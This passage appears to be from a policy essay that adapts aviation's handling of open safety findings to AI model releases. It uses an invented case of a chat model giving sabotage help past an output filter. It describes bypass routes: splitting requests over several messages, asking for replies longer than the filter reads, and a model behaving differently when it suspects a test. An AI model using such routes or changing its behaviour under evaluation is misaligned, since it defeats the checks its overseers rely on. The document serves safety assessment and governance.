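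Multiplying the two rates assumes that the model and the filter fail independently. An unusual wording that gets past the model's training may produce an answer that also gets past the filter. EASA's concept paper gives a similar warning about machine-learning components that back each other up, and tells applicants to check that the components' errors are uncorrelated. So the developer should include some harmful answers from the normal model in the test.

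### Which mitigations the developer may count

Under aviation's rules on mitigations, the AI developer can count the filter in its own app, which it controls, to the extent that the tests support it. It can't count the filter for customers who are free to switch it off, unless it has confirmed with them that they will leave it on or use something as good. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone could run the model without the filter, so the developer couldn't count the filter for people using the published weights.

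Unlike an avionics supplier, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can make the filter compulsory for every customer and update it for all of them at once. Boeing had to wait for airlines to install new software on each aircraft.

### The finding in each of the four classes

Aviation's classes rely on an agreed scale of harm, from No Safety Effect to Catastrophic. AI developers have scales for dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level, but these grade what a model can do, not how much harm a particular weakness could cause. A developer would have to publish a scale for findings before it had any findings to grade. The example borrows aviation's boundary between Minor and Major, so a finding that could lead to injuries, even ones that aren't serious, belongs in the top class.

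The class depends on details that the headline figure of 2% leaves out:

| What the developer has established | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answers could help someone cause a fatal leak, and some customers can switch off the filter | Significant | The developer can't count the filter for those customers |
| The filter is compulsory, and direct tests show that only vague, low-value answers get through | Functional | The model still misbehaves, but the remaining harm is slight |
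| The evaluator planned to test ten languages and had time only for English | Significant | Nobody knows whether the model is more dangerous in the other nine |
| A second reviewer should have checked the scoring before the report went out, did so late, and found no errors | Process | The team broke its own procedure, with no possible effect on users |
| The report gives the wrong date for the test | Life-cycle data | The document is wrong, but the result is not |

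As first described, the finding is Significant. Even if every customer kept the filter on, 300 clean trials would not be enough to lower the finding's class, because they cannot rule out a bypass rate near 1%, which would still let a persistent attacker through.

The untested languages count as Significant under EASA's rule on undetermined effects. Applied literally to a chat model, that rule would produce a Significant finding for everything nobody had tested, which is nearly everything. The rule would be more workable if it covered only tests that the developer had planned, or that an evaluator had specifically asked for and could not complete. This narrower rule would still cover cases like GPT-5.5, whose final version AISI could not properly test.

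The developer also doesn't know what people will do with the model. In aviation, an equipment maker in this position is supposed to choose Significant when the class depends on the installation, and the aircraft manufacturer can lower the class later. A hospital or a bank that builds on a chat model could likewise lower the class of a finding for its own product. Nobody can do that for the general public's use of the app, so many findings would stay Significant indefinitely, and the top class could become as crowded as EASA feared in its reply to Rolls-Royce.

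Equipment makers also sell units without knowing which aircraft they will be installed in. They state their assumptions, and the installer checks them. AI developers could state which uses and safeguards they assumed in testing. This should work fairly well for preventing accidents, because a careful customer has reason to keep to those uses and safeguards, but it won't stop someone who wants the model to help with sabotage.

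### When nobody knows the cause

Aviation requires the technical cause of Significant and Functional problems, and engineers can confirm it by reading the code, as in the frozen-altitude example. Nobody can read a large AI model this way. The SAE and EUROCAE committee likewise says that people can't directly understand the complex design of aviation's own models.

A developer can still find out when the failure occurs. Suppose 200 of the evaluator's 1,000 trials spread the request over several messages, and these produced 18 of the 20 harmful answers. The failure rate is then 9% for split requests and 0.25% for the rest. The developer can concentrate its tests on split requests and have the filter read the whole conversation instead of one answer at a time. This resembles EASA's advice to find the conditions in which a model's errors cluster and then limit or protect the model there.

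Aviation offers some support for accepting this substitute, since EASA and the FAA allow individual exceptions to the rule on causes.

But knowing the pattern that triggers a failure is weaker evidence than knowing its cause. The split requests may work because the model loses track of the conversation's purpose, or because its training contained few refusals late in a conversation. A single very long message might also work if the first explanation is right, but might not if the second is. The evaluator can test both explanations, but it can't know when its list of triggers is complete without knowing the cause. A developer that leaves a finding open without a known cause should therefore rely less on avoiding the trigger and more on safeguards that work whatever the trigger is.

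### Models that suspect a test

Aircraft software can behave differently on a test rig because the rig differs from the aircraft, as when the display team in the invented example transferred power without setting off a warning. A language model can also behave differently in a test if it detects from the details of a request that it is probably being tested. More trials of the same kind don't solve this, because the calculation for 300 clean trials is valid only if the trials resemble real use.

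The error could go in either direction. The chat model might refuse more often when it suspects an evaluator, in which case 2% is too low. It might also help more readily because it has concluded that the chemical plant doesn't exist. AISI could not rule out a similar explanation for GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its task.

One answer is to compare the tests with real use. EASA's concept paper asks applicants to decide in advance which data they will record in service, and which thresholds would show that the assumptions behind the approval no longer hold. An AI developer could sample real conversations about industrial controls, with suitable privacy protection, and commit to withdrawing the feature if the rate of harmful answers exceeded a stated limit. Because the evidence arrives only after release, this approach suits limited, reversible harms but is a poor safeguard against a single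 disaster.

The filter blocks an answer whether or not the model treated the prompt as a test, unless the model worded the answer in a way that evades the filter. Evidence about safeguards outside the model therefore deserves more weight than evidence that the model behaved well in tests.

### Combinations and retraining

Suppose another team at the invented developer has found that the filter reads only the first 5,000 words of an answer. By itself this seems minor, because the model refuses most harmful requests. But combined with the sabotage finding, it means an attacker could split the request over several messages and ask for a very long reply. Aviation's remedy works here with little change. Each record should list the mitigations it relies on, and someone should check whether another open finding weakens any of them.

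AI developers can also test combinations of findings far more easily than aircraft makers can. Forty open findings form 780 pairs, so testing each pair 300 times would take 234,000 trials. No aircraft maker could run that many flights, but software can run and score conversations automatically. Even if a pair produced no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

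Retraining is harder to fit into the aviation process. When programmers change ordinary software, they work out which parts the change affects and repeat the tests for those parts. This can fail, as Boeing found when a correction disabled the angle-of-attack alert. In a neural network, there may be no clear line between the parts a change affects and the parts it doesn't. Training the chat model to refuse questions about plant controls might also make it refuse to help a safety engineer, or change its behaviour in some area nobody thought to check.

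When an applicant trains an existing model further for a new task, EASA applies nearly all its objectives for learning and implementation again. An AI developer could follow the same principle by treating each retrained model as new and repeating the tests for every earlier finding, including the closed ones. The developer would also need broad tests in unrelated areas, since the old findings only show where earlier versions went wrong.

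Zietsman describes a useful rule from DO-330, the standard for software tools that aviation developers use. When a tool's operating environment changes, the applicant has to show that its earlier qualification still holds. If the same rule applied to AI models, a decision to leave a finding open would lapse when the developer retrained the model or changed the filter, unless the developer showed that the reasons for the decision still held. Zietsman also points to American medical regulation, where manufacturers define in advance which changes to an algorithm they may make and what level of performance would require a new submission.

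### What to disclose, and to whom

Aviation's summary report needs few changes for AI. For the invented finding, it might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | Usable help with sabotaging plant controls in 20 of 1,000 trials |
| Conditions | 9% of requests split over several messages; 0.25% of others |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Class | Significant |
| Mitigation | Filter; no harmful answers in 300 trials, which supports a rate below about 1% |
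| Outside the mitigation | Customers who switch off the filter |
| Not tested | Languages other than English |
| Related finding | The filter reads only the first 5,000 words of an answer |
| Decision | Delay release until the filter is compulsory, reads whole conversations and has blocked 300 harmful answers in direct tests; complete the language tests |
| Valid until | The next change to the model or the filter |

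In aviation, a report on open problems goes to a small number of companies and the authority, and nobody expects these readers to exploit the fault. A public AI report would also reach attackers. The developer could publish the class of failure, the failure rates, the number of trials and the reason for its decision, but give the conditions that trigger the failure only to customers who need them. Evaluators and any responsible authority would receive the exact prompts. AI developers already publish more of their test results than aviation companies do, so they would mainly be adding the reasoning that led from a result to the decision to release.

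### Someone who can refuse

The last step depends on an authority whose approval the company needs, and most AI releases have none. A developer can therefore complete every entry in the table honestly, conclude that a Significant finding is acceptable, and release the model the same day.

A designee's authority comes from the FAA, which can withdraw it, take back the decision or refuse approval, whereas an AI company's internal safety board gets its authority from the company, whose leaders can overrule it. Defenders of the present arrangement could reply that aviation is less independent than it looks, since the designee who agreed to Boeing's delay in fixing the alert was a Boeing employee, but the FAA still had those powers over the designee.

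Without a regulator, a developer could give an outside evaluator a formal right to recommend against release, and promise to publish the recommendation with its own response. Apollo has already advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published that advice. The developer could still release the model, but customers and governments would know that it had overruled the evaluator. Large customers could go further and make their contracts conditional on the evaluator not recommending against release, which would give the recommendation some of the force of a refusal, at least for their own use of the model.

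A government that wanted real power to refuse a release would need expertise and access as well as a law. EASA advises aviation authorities to consider what expertise, documents, test evidence and audit access they need to oversee AI, and which parts they can review themselves. The embedded assessors at OpenAI have only some of that access. An authority with no more access would often have to accept the developer's explanation of why a finding was safe to leave open.
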